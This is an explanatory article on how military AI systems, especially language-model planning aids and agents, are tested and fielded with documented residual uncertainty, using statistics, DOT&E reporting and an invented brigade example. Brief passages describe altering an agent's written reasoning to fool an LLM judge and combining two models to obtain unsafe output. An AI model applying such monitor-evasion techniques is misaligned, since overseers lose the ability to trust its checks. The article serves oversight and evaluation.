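# Documenting and Accepting Residual Uncertainty When Fielding Incompletely Tested Military AI

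## What does it mean to field a military AI system that has not been fully tested?

Fielding a military system means issuing it to units for use in operations. Armed forces test a system first, but the tests cover only some of the conditions the units will meet. Testers document what they did not test, and an authorized official decides whether the evidence is good enough and formally accepts the remaining risk of harm. Armies made such decisions about tanks and missiles long before they bought any artificial intelligence, but AI makes them harder because testers can say less about how it will behave outside the conditions they tried. This is especially true of large language models, which are programs trained on huge amounts of text that answer requests in ordinary language.

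The United States has the fullest public record of how this works. In June 2026 its Department of Defense (also called the Department of War since September 2025) launched Agent Network, a set of AI agents that scan intelligence and operational systems and present options to commanders. The announcement promised "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight". *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) examines how much confidence current methods can justify in such a promise, and what officials should do with the remaining uncertainty.

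### From developer to commander

Richard and colleagues separate three activities that people conflate in ordinary speech. Testing produces data about how a system behaves under stated conditions. Evaluation applies judgement to the data. Finally, an official, usually outside the test organisation, decides whether to field the system by weighing that judgement against operational need, cost and schedule. The official can therefore field a system that testers have reported performs badly, or one about which they have had little to say.

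Testing has two main forms. In developmental testing, the developer and the programme office, or people working for them, look for faults and check the system against its specification. In operational testing, an independent agency has typical users try the system under realistic conditions to find out whether they can do their job with it. Under the Department of Defense's *DoD Instruction 5000.98* (2024), each US military department has an operational test agency that reports directly to the head of its service. The Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E, which also stands for the director's office), is the Pentagon's independent testing official and sits above these agencies. For programmes on an oversight list, DOT&E must approve the plan before operational testing starts.

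| Who | What they produce | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | The system, its own test results and, for an AI model, often a model card: a short document on what the model is for, how the developer evaluated it and where it is weak | Programme manager |
| Programme manager, the official responsible for developing and delivering the system | A test strategy; an account of the known hazards and the safeguards against them | Test agency; risk acceptance authority |
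| Operational test agency | A test report, including test limitations | Service chief and programme manager; also DOT&E for programmes on the oversight list |
| Risk acceptance authority, the official entitled to decide on the record to carry a risk of harm | A signed acceptance | Programme manager |
| Authorizing official, who accepts the security risk of running an information system | An authority to operate (ATO), the formal permission to run the system on a military network | Programme manager; network staff |
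| Commander | Orders on how the unit may use the system; reports of faults | The unit; programme manager |

The current US system-safety standard requires a representative of the future users to formally concur before anyone accepts a risk rated Serious or High, according to the passage quoted in *Element 7 accept risk and document*, a page on AcqNotes, a private reference site about defence purchasing.

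A test limitation is a stated way in which a test fell short of the conditions of real use. For example, the testers may have had no enemy jammer, or engineers may have operated the system instead of soldiers. A Department of Defense instruction requires test agencies to list limitations and their expected effect on the evaluation in the test plan, and to record the limitations again in the report. The instruction does not list the commander who will use the system among the report's recipients.

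*Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (National Academies, 2023; DAF is the Department of the Air Force) describes how the US Air Force has traditionally separated developmental and operational testing for aircraft. An aircraft that fails operational testing goes back to the developmental testers. One that passes goes to units and reaches "initial operating capability" once an ordinary unit can use it effectively. "Full operational capability" may follow years later, after more development and testing. Even when the process runs in order, therefore, systems enter service before testing ends.

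AI has not fitted the sequence well. The committee found that, as of 2023, there was no clear line between developmental and operational testing for AI, and the Air Force had no standard process for testing AI within its major programmes. The few examples, including the Pentagon's AI programme Project Maven, were capabilities that the service had added to existing systems after fielding, outside the usual purchasing route.

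### Residual risk and residual uncertainty

Residual risk is the estimated chance and severity of harm that remain after all chosen safeguards are in place. The phrase comes from safety engineering. Under the Department of Defense's *MIL STD 882D System Safety*, the appropriate authority reviews the hazards and accepts the "residual mishap risk". Its replacement, 882E, dropped the phrase, according to briefing slides from the National Defense Industrial Association (NDIA). It uses "target risk" for the level the programme manager expects to reach once the planned safeguards work, and "event risk" for the risk of a hazard in a particular hardware and software configuration during a particular event, such as a test or a fielding. Outside the standard, residual risk remains the common term.

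Whatever the estimate is called, an analyst makes it by naming a hazard, then rating how severe the harm could be (death, injury, lost equipment, environmental damage) and how probable it is. An official can then accept or refuse the risk.

Residual uncertainty is what nobody knows about a system's behaviour when it is fielded, including whether anyone can estimate its risk at all. On paper, this uncertainty is easy to confuse with an estimated risk. When a hazard log rates a failure as "remote", the official who signs sees the same word whether the rating rests on thousands of trials in which testers looked for the failure and never saw it, or on an engineer's hunch and no trials.

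Three cases need keeping apart, and the examples that follow are illustrations from the literature, with no field results behind them.

*Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty* (Browne and Bailey, 2025) describes a target-recognition system that does very well in clear weather and fails in fog. If testers have run it in fog and measured the drop, they can report an error rate. The commander can then forbid its use in fog, and an official can quantify the residual risk, which is the harm that might still occur if someone ignores the order.

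A **known unknown** is a condition or behaviour that testers know they did not test. Browne and Bailey also describe a vision system trained mostly on desert terrain and then used in jungle. Testers who never had access to jungle can report this as a test limitation, but they cannot give an error rate for it. An official can still order more tests, keep the system out of the jungle, or knowingly accept the gap.

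Testers can leave a gap in testing without noticing it. Richard and colleagues imagine a system that proposes how to move units around a theatre. One proposal moves a maintenance unit between support areas. Another removes the force that screens the main attack, an hour before the attack begins. Testers who sort proposals by type class both as reassignments of units and test a single example. They then record the whole category as covered and list no test limitation, because they haven't noticed one.

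Uncharacterised behaviour is behaviour on which no test evidence exists, and it includes both known unknowns and gaps that nobody has noticed. An official can weigh a known unknown and sign for it, but can accept only in general terms that unnoticed gaps exist. Browne and Bailey concede that some unnoticed gaps will always exist, and ask for documented tests and a clear understanding of the system's limits rather than complete confidence.

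### Why every weapon goes into service partly untested

The first reason a system cannot be fully tested is that there are too many combinations of conditions. If ten conditions might affect a missile, such as weather, range, terrain and jamming, and each has four settings, there are 4^10, or 1,048,576, combinations. A test range that fired a hundred missiles a day would need almost 29 years to try each one once. Other conditions cannot be tested at any budget, because a weapon may serve for decades and meet enemy equipment that does not exist when its testers write their report.

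Testers therefore have to choose which inputs to try. A common method is to sort inputs into classes that should produce the same kind of behaviour, test one member of each class, and run extra trials at the edges between classes. US policy is written on the assumption that testing will be selective. Programmes carry out a "risk-based level of testing" assessment, which the Department of Defense defines as working out how much independent testing a programme needs for a defensible scope.

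Testing only selected conditions works tolerably for an artillery shell because physics lets an engineer who knows where the shell lands at two barrel elevations estimate where it lands at one in between. The Pentagon's developmental-test office doubts that testers can make similar estimates for machine learning. On its undated web page *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems*, the office says that small changes in input often produce chaotic changes in output, and that no underlying theory lets a tester reason from tested conditions to untested ones. How much a set of trials can still establish is a statistical question.

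### What a general-purpose model changes

A general-purpose model is an AI model, such as a large language model, that can do many tasks nobody listed in advance. A radar's specification lists a finite number of functions, which testers can check one by one. A language model bought to summarise reports will also translate an intercepted message, draft a legal opinion or estimate a fuel requirement if a user asks. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023), which includes the Air Force chapter, treats choosing requirements to test against as a fundamental and persistent problem for AI in general. Language models make this harder because each new user request can add a requirement.

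Richard and colleagues also note, citing earlier experiments, that repeated runs of a language model can differ substantially even under settings that users expect to give identical answers. They imagine two staffs who put the same problem to the same planning system and receive different options, though neither staff has made a mistake. Grading one plan shows only whether that plan is sound, so to judge the system a tester has to run the same problem many times and measure how much the results vary.

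The third difficulty is that commercial suppliers often release new versions of their models, and each new version differs from the one in the test report. Freezing the version helps only in part, because behaviour can also change when someone edits the model's standing instructions, connects a new tool or lets the system accumulate memory. The developmental-test office calls fixed configurations for testing "a thing of the past". The Department of Defense's AI manual for testers, *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), tells them to withhold an independent set of test data from developers, but it excludes generative AI, which includes language models.

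Incomplete testing predates AI. Large conventional software also has more possible states than testers can check, and the Academies' committee held that the systems engineering principles behind earlier aircraft and weapons apply equally to AI. Richard and colleagues accept that testing has always been selective, but they argue that the established ways of choosing a sample need a boundary around the system's inputs and behaviour, and that AI agents weaken that boundary. They infer this from the properties of agents and from 240 publicly documented test practices. Nobody has yet confirmed it in operational tests, and classified programmes may have found ways to handle the problem. Some of the argument also concerns agents that keep memory and call on other agents, which a plain language model need not do.

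Their remedy is to make narrower claims, such as that a system is fit for one named role under stated assumptions. This gives testers a defined range of uses to sample. But it also depends on users staying within that role, which is hard to guarantee when they can type any request into a text box.

### An invented planning aid

An invented case puts all of these categories into one system. No such system, brigade or test programme exists.

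The invented planning aid uses a language model to draft courses of action (alternative plans for reaching an objective) for the staff of a brigade of about 4,000 soldiers. A staff officer types in the objective, software adds the brigade's recent reports and map data, and the model returns three drafts, each with a scheme of movement, a timetable and a supply estimate. Officers check, rewrite or discard the drafts, and the commander chooses a plan. The aid cannot issue orders, has no connection to any weapon and keeps no memory between sessions. A contractor built it on a commercial model. The supplier replaces that model about every four months and withdraws the old version soon afterwards. The brigade deploys to a mountainous region in ten weeks.

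In developmental testing, the contractor ran 400 written planning problems through the aid once each, and former staff officers graded the drafts. No draft sent troops through an area that the reports marked as mined. Fifty of the problems involved night movement, and in ten of those the aid overstated how fast supply columns could travel. As a safeguard against this tested weakness, the staff must now recalculate every night timetable from the army's standard movement tables. The residual risk is the chance that a busy officer skips the recalculation, together with the harm to a column still on the road at daylight.

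In operational testing an independent agency watched one trained brigade staff use the aid for 30 planning sessions during a two-week exercise on temperate lowland, with a working network. Its report lists these test limitations, each of them a known unknown:

- no mountain, arctic or urban terrain
- no false reports planted by an enemy
- no reports in other languages from allied units
- no network failures
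- no repeated runs of the same problem
- no version of the model other than the one under test

Nobody in the invented case has noticed another gap. When two reports disagree about where a unit is, the aid tends to adopt whichever appears later in the text it receives. The drafts were right in testing and during the exercise because the reports were always in time order, so the later one was also the more recent. On a mountain network, reports will arrive late and out of sequence, and the aid may use an outdated location. The test report doesn't list this limitation, so the officials who sign for the aid will not know to ask about it.

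## What can test results say about conditions that were never tested?

Statisticians can use test results to estimate a limit on how often a system will fail, provided that future use resembles the tests. Officials who field a partly tested system also need to know how it will perform in conditions unlike those tested.

### What a run of successes establishes

In the invented case, the contractor gave the planning aid 400 written problems, and none of its drafts sent troops through an area that the reports marked as mined. The aid may still make that error, but the results suggest that it is rare on problems of the same kind.

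To find the limit, suppose that the aid makes the error with a fixed probability p on each problem, and that the results are independent of one another. The chance of n successes in a row is then (1 − p)^n. If p were 5%, a run of 400 successes would have about one chance in 800 million. If p were 0.1%, the run would happen two times out of three. By convention, statisticians draw the line at the value of p that would have given the run a 5% chance. They solve (1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives:

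p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If a system succeeds in all n trials, the 95% upper limit on its failure rate is roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. A tester who calculates limits this way will set them too low at most one time in twenty. The limit is about 1% after 300 successes and 0.75% after the contractor's 400. The independent agency watched 30 sessions, and none produced a draft with a unit in the wrong place, but the limit on that error is 9.5%, or about one session in ten.

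Showing that a system fails less than once in a million trials takes about three million trials without a failure. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Robots Deployed in Extreme Environments* (2018) repeats a finding from the early 1990s that testers cannot feasibly run enough trials to demonstrate very low failure rates.

The calculation also depends on independent results and stable conditions. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, require each observation to come from a stable pattern of use and from one narrow slice of conditions. Their example of a slice is a city junction with traffic signals, on a dry day, at 10 to 15 metres per second, with version 5.2 of the software. The same junction at another speed is a different slice. A vehicle's successive decisions also affect one another, so Salako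 and Muhammad regard independence as an approximation at best.

The planning aid's 400 problems might not be independent either. Suppose the contractor's writers made them by changing the names and numbers in 40 basic scenarios, and the aid handles all ten versions of a scenario alike. The contractor then has only 40 independent results, and the limit rises from 0.75% to 7.2%. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, found cases in which a record with no failures justifies less confidence than a record with some. One possible explanation is that a record with no failures can come from closely linked tests as well as from a reliable system.

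Testers need to log the type of failure too. Salako and Muhammad consider a monitor that can fail by stopping a car for no reason or by missing a real danger. They show that counting both types of failure together can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when assessors try to interpret the log cautiously. A pass-or-fail log of the aid's drafts would have the same weakness, because it would count a clumsy timetable the same as a route through a minefield.

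### The untested share of real use

Now let a share u of real use fall outside the tested conditions. The tests put no limit on the failure rate there, so in the worst case the system fails every time. The worst-case limit for all use is:

(1 − u) × tested limit + u

With 300 successes and u at 5%, this comes to 0.95 × 1% + 5%, or about 5.9%. More tests of the same kind reduce only the first term.

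| Failure-free tests | Limit if all use is tested | Limit if 5% is untested | Limit if 20% is untested |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1.0% | 5.9% | 20.8% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 5.1% | 20.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 5.0% | 20.0% |

A few tests in the neglected conditions lower the overall limit far more than extra tests in conditions already covered. Sixty trials there without a failure would limit the failure rate in those conditions to 4.9%. Combined with the original 300, they would lower the overall limit from 5.9% to about 1.2%, although the chance that both limits hold is nearer 90% than 95%. A programme office with money for 60 more trials should therefore spend it on the conditions that testers have listed as known unknowns.

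The formula needs a value for u, and nobody has one for a gap that nobody has noticed. Testers can estimate u if they have a sample of real use. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) adapts a method from species counting to estimate how much of a system's use falls in situations for which its data contain too few examples. But the sample has to come from the place where the unit will work. The invented brigade is going to mountains and the agency tested on lowland, so u is close to 100%, and so is the worst-case limit. The staff may have good reasons to expect better, but the trial count cannot be one of them.

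### Covering pairs of conditions

Testers who cannot try every combination of conditions can choose a small set that covers the combinations most likely to cause trouble. The missile in the previous section had ten conditions with four settings each, which makes 1,048,576 combinations. Ten conditions form 45 pairs, and each pair has 4 × 4 = 16 combinations of settings, so there are 720 pairs of settings to cover. Each test covers 45 of them, and a few dozen well-chosen tests can include every pair, such as fog with jamming, or long range with mountainous terrain. Engineers call this pairwise testing, and they call such a list of tests a covering array.

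The method is based on experience with ordinary software. According to *Active Learning with Combinatorial Coverage* (2023), interactions between only a few parameters account for most failures. If a fault appears whenever two particular settings are combined, a pairwise test set always includes a test that triggers it.

Pairwise testing can miss faults that occur only when three settings combine. Ten conditions produce 7,680 triples of settings, and a test covers 120 of them, so 30 tests leave more than half of the triples untried. Pairwise testing also depends on the testers listing the right conditions. In the invented case, the aid uses an outdated location when two reports disagree and arrive out of order. Pairwise testing would catch this interaction of two conditions if "order of arrival" were on the list, but nobody listed it. Measured conditions such as temperature cause a smaller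 problem, because testers have to divide them into a few bands and can miss a fault that appears at one point within a band.

Language models add two difficulties. Their output varies between runs, so one pass on a pair of conditions shows little. The zero-failure formula with n = 1 gives an upper limit of 95% on the failure rate. The premise that most failures depend on only a few conditions also has no established basis for language models. A conventional program usually decides what to do by checking a few values at a time, whereas a language model computes each word from everything in its input, so a failure could depend on many details of a long request, though nobody has shown that most failures do. Richard and colleagues call the premise unvalidated for systems built from AI agents. Researchers have used combinatorial methods on other neural networks, but *TestifAI* (2026) notes that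 this work measures the diversity of the tests and does not predict how combinations will affect the model's behaviour.

### Estimating the failures nobody has seen

Another method, the Good–Turing estimate, uses the failures testers found to estimate how many types of failure they missed. The statistician I. J. Good published it in 1953, developing an idea of Alan Turing's.

Suppose testers run 500 sessions with a language-model assistant and sort every failure by type. Some types recur, and 15 appear exactly once, each in a different session. This means 15 of the 500 sessions, or 3%, contain a type found in no other session. The Good–Turing estimate is that the next session also has about a 3% chance of showing a new type. At that rate, a unit running ten sessions a day would meet its first new type after three or four days on average. The estimate does not measure how serious the new type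 will be.

The estimate can also be imprecise. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) reproduces a mathematical bound on the error, which depends on the number of samples. For 500 sessions and 95% confidence, the bound is about 23 percentage points either side of the 3% estimate. The usual error is smaller, because the bound has to hold for every possible distribution of failure types, but testers would need about 28,500 sessions to guarantee a margin of three points.

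Software testers have used the method for several years in fuzzing, which means running a program on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs to see whether any of them makes it crash or misbehave. Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, compared fuzzing to an ecologist's survey of insects in a rainforest, where each input is a captured insect and each path through the program, or each bug, is a species. If fuzzing has found no bug, the estimated chance that the next input reveals any new species is an upper limit on the chance that it exposes a bug. Software testers call the chance of exposing a bug the "residual risk", a narrower meaning than the military one because it leaves out severity. Böhme tested the estimates on six open-source programs, over a total of 8.2 months of fuzzing, and found reasonably low bias.

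Later work found that the standard estimates of risk can be too low or too high. Many modern fuzzers change their inputs in response to what they have already discovered, and *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021) showed that the standard estimates then substantially understate the risk. An engineer who relied on them might need a campaign many times longer to reach the intended level of safety. *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis* (Lee and Böhme, 2025) found overestimates, which arise because one input can reach many new parts of a program together and the usual method counts each part as a separate discovery. In the paper's example, a single run that visits 23 new parts gives an estimate of 23, which is impossible for a probability. The paper's correction instead counts the runs that contain something seen only once, and its typical error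 on real programs was a fifth of the usual method's.

*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) adapts the idea to AI systems and to the question of when to stop testing. Testers who recalculate an estimate after every session and stop at the first low figure will stop too early too often, because each recalculation is another opportunity for a misleadingly low result. To avoid this, the paper uses an imaginary gambler who, for each candidate value of the chance of a new failure, bets that new failures are rarer than that. The gambler wins a little after each session without a new type of failure and loses more after each session with one. If the candidate value is right or too low, the gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever multiplying the starting stake by twenty. Reaching that point therefore rules the value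 out, and testers can check the winnings as often as they like. On a collection of real sessions with AI coding agents, the method produced tighter limits than a simple correction of the Good–Turing estimate.

The method requires testers to recognise a failure, to decide whether its type is new, and to draw tasks from the same distribution as real use. Li and colleagues allow for tasks drawn from a different distribution if the testers know how it differs. Testers could then give extra weight to mountain sessions if these were rare in the tests, but the invented agency has none. If the night-movement error was the only type of failure the contractor found, it occurred ten times and no type occurred exactly once, so the Good–Turing estimate for the aid is zero. That estimate is reasonable for written problems like the contractor's, but it does not cover reports that arrive out of order.

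### Eight assumptions behind the tests

The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) says that comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components and warns that results from particular tests are hard to generalise. It leaves generative AI to future editions.

Richard and colleagues tried to identify the assumptions needed to generalise from test results to untested conditions. They extracted 240 test practices from 26 documents on testing AI and autonomous systems, mostly from US, UK and NATO bodies. They then listed what each practice assumes about the system under test, keeping an assumption only if the practice's description stated or directly implied it. They also held about a dozen interviews with people they found through personal contacts. They identified eight assumptions and argue that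 AI agents weaken all of them. They exclude AI that answers a single request and retains nothing afterwards. That describes the invented planning aid fairly well, so the last column below extends their argument.

| Assumption | What testers rely on | How an agent weakens it | The invented planning aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded behaviour | They can sort what the system may do into classes and sample each | It works out its own actions on the way to a goal | Weakened: staff can type any request |
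| Specifiable inputs | They know the inputs when they design the test | It chooses which sources to consult | Partly holds: software supplies the reports, but an enemy may plant false ones |
| Fixed connections | The set of linked tools and platforms is settled before fielding | It can gain tools and further agents in service | Holds |
| Repeatable behaviour | Repeated trials are independent draws from a stable process | Early variation carries into every later step | Weakened: drafts may vary between runs |
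| Current evidence | Results stay valid until someone declares a change | Its memory alters its behaviour while the software stays the same | Holds until the supplier replaces the model |
| Stable objective | The goal stays as it was when they designed the test | It reorders priorities as the situation changes | Holds: an officer types the goal each time |
| Composability | Parts behave together as they did separately | Agents pass one another text that nobody specified | Partly holds: the supplier tested the model outside the aid |
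| Supervisability | An operator understands the system and has time to stop it | It acts faster, and on more things, than one person can follow | Depends on how busy the staff are |

The three statistical methods also depend on these assumptions. The zero-failure limit requires repeatable behaviour and current evidence. Pairwise testing requires inputs that testers can specify. The Good–Turing estimate requires that failures fall into recognisable types and that sessions represent real use.

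Richard and colleagues ran no experiments, and most of the literature they reviewed predates the use of agents, so their argument is an inference. It is a good reason to examine a test report closely, but it doesn't show that any particular system will fail.

They think testers can still support some narrower claims. One is that a system is fit for a single named role, an approach borrowed from the self-driving car industry, which declares the roads, speeds and weather in which a car is meant to operate. They concede that a battlefield is harder to describe this way because an enemy is trying to change it. Testers can also claim that results vary between repeated runs only within a stated range, provided that every run used the same version, tools and starting memory.

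Another recoverable claim concerns the steps an agent takes. An agent can take an unsafe action and still reach an acceptable final answer, so testers would grade the whole sequence. Grading thousands of sequences by hand is slow, so developers often use a second language model as the judge. Richard and colleagues consider such judges useful for sorting cases but unfit for certification. They cite work in which altering an agent's written reasoning without changing its actions raised the judge's false positive rate by up to 90%.

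One kind of claim concerns rules that ordinary software enforces while the system runs. A program can check each action before it takes effect and block any that breaks a rule. The rule must be precise, so "never request fire without authorisation" can work, but "support the commander's intent" is too vague. For what remains without evidence, one proposal is to set an expiry date and name an owner.

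### When judgement and safeguards can fill the gap

An experienced engineer might object that the formula's worst case is absurd, because nobody believes the planning aid will fail every time it is used in mountainous terrain. Engineers have always extrapolated from limited tests, and armies add checks when they field new equipment in case the engineers are wrong. Both points have merit.

Conservative Bayesian inference combines judgement with test results. An assessor states only the beliefs they can defend, and the calculation assumes the most pessimistic situation consistent with them. For example, an assessor may be 90% confident, from earlier systems, that the failure rate is no higher than 0.1%. The calculation then assigns the remaining 10% of belief to a failure rate just above 1%, the highest rate the programme is willing to tolerate. After 300 failure-free tests, the assessor can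 be 99.3% confident that the rate is no higher than 1%. With an initial confidence of 50% the result is 93.8%, and with 10% it is 63%. The tests raise confidence in every case, but high final confidence also depends heavily on a sound initial judgement. Earlier versions of the method assumed no failures during testing, but *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) extends it to AI systems that do fail.

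The assessor has to judge how the system will perform in the conditions where it will be used. If the 300 tests took place on lowland and nothing connects performance there to performance in mountains, the tests give no evidence about mountains. An official who accepts the system for use there is then relying only on the assessor's opinion. That opinion deserves weight if it rests on a theory that holds in both places, as physics does for an artillery shell, or on a record of similar systems that moved from one setting to the other. The Pentagon's developmental-test office doubts that such a theory exists for language models, and the record for them is short.

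Safeguards are a better option because they can lower the limit below the minimum that more testing can reach. Suppose that a check on the aid's drafts catches 90% of the bad ones. The worst-case limit then falls from 5.9% to about 0.6%. One good check is a simple program that rejects any route through an area marked as mined. Testers can verify it separately, and it compares a route with a boundary the same way on a mountain as on a plain. It works regardless of why the language model proposed the route, although it can't detect a minefield that nobody has reported.

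The calculation does not hold when the check fails for the same reason as the system. If the language model that reviews the drafts is built on the same commercial model as the one that writes them, the two may share a blind spot. Richard and colleagues raise this risk for fleets built on one or two underlying models. They also cite an experiment in which an attacker obtained unsafe output 43% of the time by combining two models, compared with less than 3% when attacking either model alone. Human reviewers watch a reliable system less closely and are slower to step in, so a 90% catch rate from a two-week exercise may not last through months of use.

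The 90% catch rate also needs evidence from the untested conditions. If the aid puts a unit in the wrong place in 5% of drafts and officers catch nine in ten of these errors, 0.5% of drafts go out with the error. In the invented brigade, officers read the same reports in the same order as the aid, so they may also mistake the last report to arrive for the most recent one. If they miss eight in ten errors, 4% of drafts go out with the error. Recalculating the night timetable from movement tables does not help, because the calculation starts from the wrong location. Testers could have found the fault on lowland by shuffling the order of the reports in some of the 400 written problems.

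## How do test agencies report what they did not test?

Operational testers in the United States list the conditions they did not test in the limitations section of their report. For the programmes it oversees, DOT&E also judges whether the testing was adequate and what the results show about the system. Section 139 of title 10 of the US Code requires its director to report to Congress every year. Congress created the office in 1983 after scandals over the M16 rifle, which malfunctioned in Vietnam, and the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun, which failed its tests, according to a letter from Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross (Senator Warren's office, 2026).

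### The parts of a test report

DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) explains that each of the office's reports assesses the adequacy of the testing and then up to four qualities of "the unit equipped with the system under test". Operational effectiveness is whether the unit can carry out its missions with the system in realistic conditions. Suitability is whether the unit can keep the system working and use it safely, which depends on reliability, availability and training. Survivability is whether it can withstand attack, including cyber attack, and lethality is how well a weapon destroys its targets. Because these assessments cover the unit and its equipment together, testers of the invented planning aid would judge its drafts after the brigade's officers had checked them.

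The adequacy finding is about the test rather than the system. A system can fail an adequate test, which shows that it has a fault, or do well in an inadequate one, in which case the result covers only the conditions the testers tried. In fiscal 2025, which ended on 30 September, DOT&E made this finding for 26 systems. It rated the testing adequate for 16, partially adequate for six and not adequate for four, so it thought the evidence fell short in some way for almost two-fifths of them. It describes these proportions as comparable to those of the previous nine years.

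DOT&E gives several causes, including too little data, weak simulations and systems that went to units before any operational test. Another is that the system testers tried did not represent the one units received, a problem that would affect almost any product built on a commercial language model.

The limitations are more specific. Those that DOT&E highlighted in fiscal 2025 include:

- safety rules that kept testers from trying something
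- networks or subsystems that were off limits to cyber testers
- test ranges or instruments that made conditions unrealistic
- computer models that nobody had validated
- uses of the system that nobody tried

The statement that testers "did not test all operational use cases" works well for a radar, because a reader can check it against the specification. For a general-purpose model, it is true of every possible test, so it is useful only if the testers name the uses they tried and the likely ones they left out.

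Some limitations recur because a programme manager can report them but usually can't remove them. DOT&E says that the Navy needs a mobile target that accurately represents a diesel-electric submarine, and that recent electronic-warfare programmes for ships had only two threat models validated by the intelligence agencies. The Army has lost the fighter aircraft that used to play the enemy in its air-defence tests. For AI-enabled systems, DOT&E sees a shortage of people with the expertise in software integration and data analysis needed to quantify performance and risk.

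### When the data do not support a verdict

The verdicts on the system follow the adequacy finding. DOT&E published 28 system evaluations in fiscal 2025 and could reach a verdict on each quality in fewer than half of them.

| Quality | Systems with a verdict | Met the standard | Partly met it | Did not meet it | Share that met it, fiscal 2016–2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effectiveness | 11 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 53% (89 of 167) |
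| Suitability | 13 | 3 | 2 | 8 | 48% (77 of 159) |
| Survivability | 12 | 6 | 2 | 4 | 30% (40 of 132) |

Eleven systems are too few to show that the drop in effectiveness from 53% to 36% is a trend. If the true rate were still 53%, eleven systems would receive four or fewer favourable verdicts about one time in five. The systems also differ from year to year.

The reports without a verdict are more relevant to residual uncertainty. In ten of the 28, DOT&E could not assess one or more of effectiveness, suitability and survivability because early testing had produced too little data. In eight, it never planned to assess one of these qualities, because an earlier report had covered it or because it was out of scope. A missing verdict can therefore mean that the question was answered in an earlier report or that it cannot be answered yet, and only the accompanying explanation shows which.

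When DOT&E lacks the data to judge a system's effectiveness, suitability or survivability, it comments on "progress towards" them. The wording is accurate, since a system in early testing may well be improving, but a busy reader could take it for a mild endorsement when it means the office does not know whether the system works. A verdict of "not effective" is more useful to an official because it is based on evidence and usually comes with a reason, such as poor reliability or a mission the unit could not complete.

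Entries on individual programmes can be just as indirect. *DOT&E Advises Completion Of Adequate Testing For Large Penetrator Smart Fuze*, an article in Defense Daily, quotes the entry on a new fuze for the Air Force's largest bunker-busting bomb. DOT&E advised the service to keep funding the test activities in a draft plan "in order to successfully complete adequate testing". The fuze is not an AI system, but the entry illustrates the style, because readers have to infer from advice about funding that adequate testing is not yet complete. The annual totals do not separate AI-enabled systems from the rest, so readers cannot tell from them how often tests of AI fall short.

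In the invented case, the agency could honestly describe the testing as adequate for planning on temperate lowland but not in mountains. It could find the brigade staff effective when using the aid on lowland, but it should give no verdict on their effectiveness in mountains.

The wording of each limitation matters too. "Testing took place on temperate lowland" is true, but it leaves the reader to work out the consequences. The following entry, also invented, does that work:

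> We tested the aid on temperate lowland because the exercise area had no mountains. We have no data on its movement estimates for steep or unpaved roads and cannot estimate how often they would be wrong. A unit in mountains should treat every timetable as untested. Testing the aid on sixty planning problems with mountain maps would give a first limit on the error rate.

The entry includes the untested condition, the reason for the gap, the output it affects, and what would narrow it. US test agencies already have to state how they expect a limitation to affect their evaluation, but the advice to the unit goes beyond this requirement.

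In the invented case, nobody has noticed that the aid's handling of out-of-order reports is untested, so no wording in the test report can disclose it. Someone outside the programme may spot such a gap by reading the test plan, which is part of the value of DOT&E's approval. In fiscal 2025 the office approved 87 test plans and 28 test strategies or master plans, which set out a programme's testing as a whole. It refused one test plan and one master plan because the programmes lacked the resources to validate the simulations they relied on. Many approvals came with conditions, such as testing every intended capability or covering more of the operational environment, including arctic and tropical conditions. A reviewer who asks how a system performs in the arctic can reveal an unnoticed gap before the test begins, while the programme can still address it.

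### What the manual for testing AI requires

The Department of Defense added *DoD Manual 5000.101* for AI. It took effect on 9 December 2024 and applies to every route by which the Pentagon buys equipment. Its central safeguard is to divide the data into four sets. Developers train a model on one and tune it on another. Developers and testers share a third, so that they measure the trained model in the same way. The testers hold back the fourth, the independent test set, which has no examples in common with the others.

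The independent set must represent real operations and allow for false or erroneous inputs. It must also include examples unlike the training data, to test whether the model still works when conditions change, and it should grow over time. If the manual covered the invented planning aid, the aid's testers would have had to consider inputs such as false reports.

The manual gives two examples of how testers might decide that their data are adequate. They can measure how far the test data differ from the training data, since a model may do well on examples that closely resemble its training examples. They can also check whether combinations of features that occur in the operational environment appear in the test set. The second check resembles the pairwise method and also misses any feature that nobody listed.

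Each programme's test strategy must include model cards, as well as data cards describing how developers collected, processed and used the data. Another paragraph only asks the programme manager to develop such cards "as necessary". Both provisions give the cards to the people planning the tests, and a commander may never see them.

The manual's most ambitious requirement concerns untested conditions. Test organisations must set out the "operational space", the whole range of conditions in which units will use the system, then gather evidence and give reasons for the performance they expect "across the full space". They must make an argument that connects the tested conditions to the others, but they don't have to test every condition.

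This is a good rule for an image classifier that has to recognise vehicles in known terrain and weather. The testers can list these conditions, test some combinations, and explain why performance should change smoothly between them. If they can't explain it, they have a limitation to report. But there is no such list of conditions for a language model that accepts free text. A programme required to define the operational space would still have to say which requests the model is meant to handle, and that would be valuable in itself.

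However, the manual's paragraph on reports is a single sentence that refers test organisations to the general rules for all systems. It does not require the report to include the rationale, or to mark which parts of it rest on data and which on judgement. A tester could therefore record the rationale only in a working file, and readers of the report would see only the conclusion. The manual does require test organisations to document unexpected outcomes in the operational environment, which would be a useful record of gaps as units discover them.

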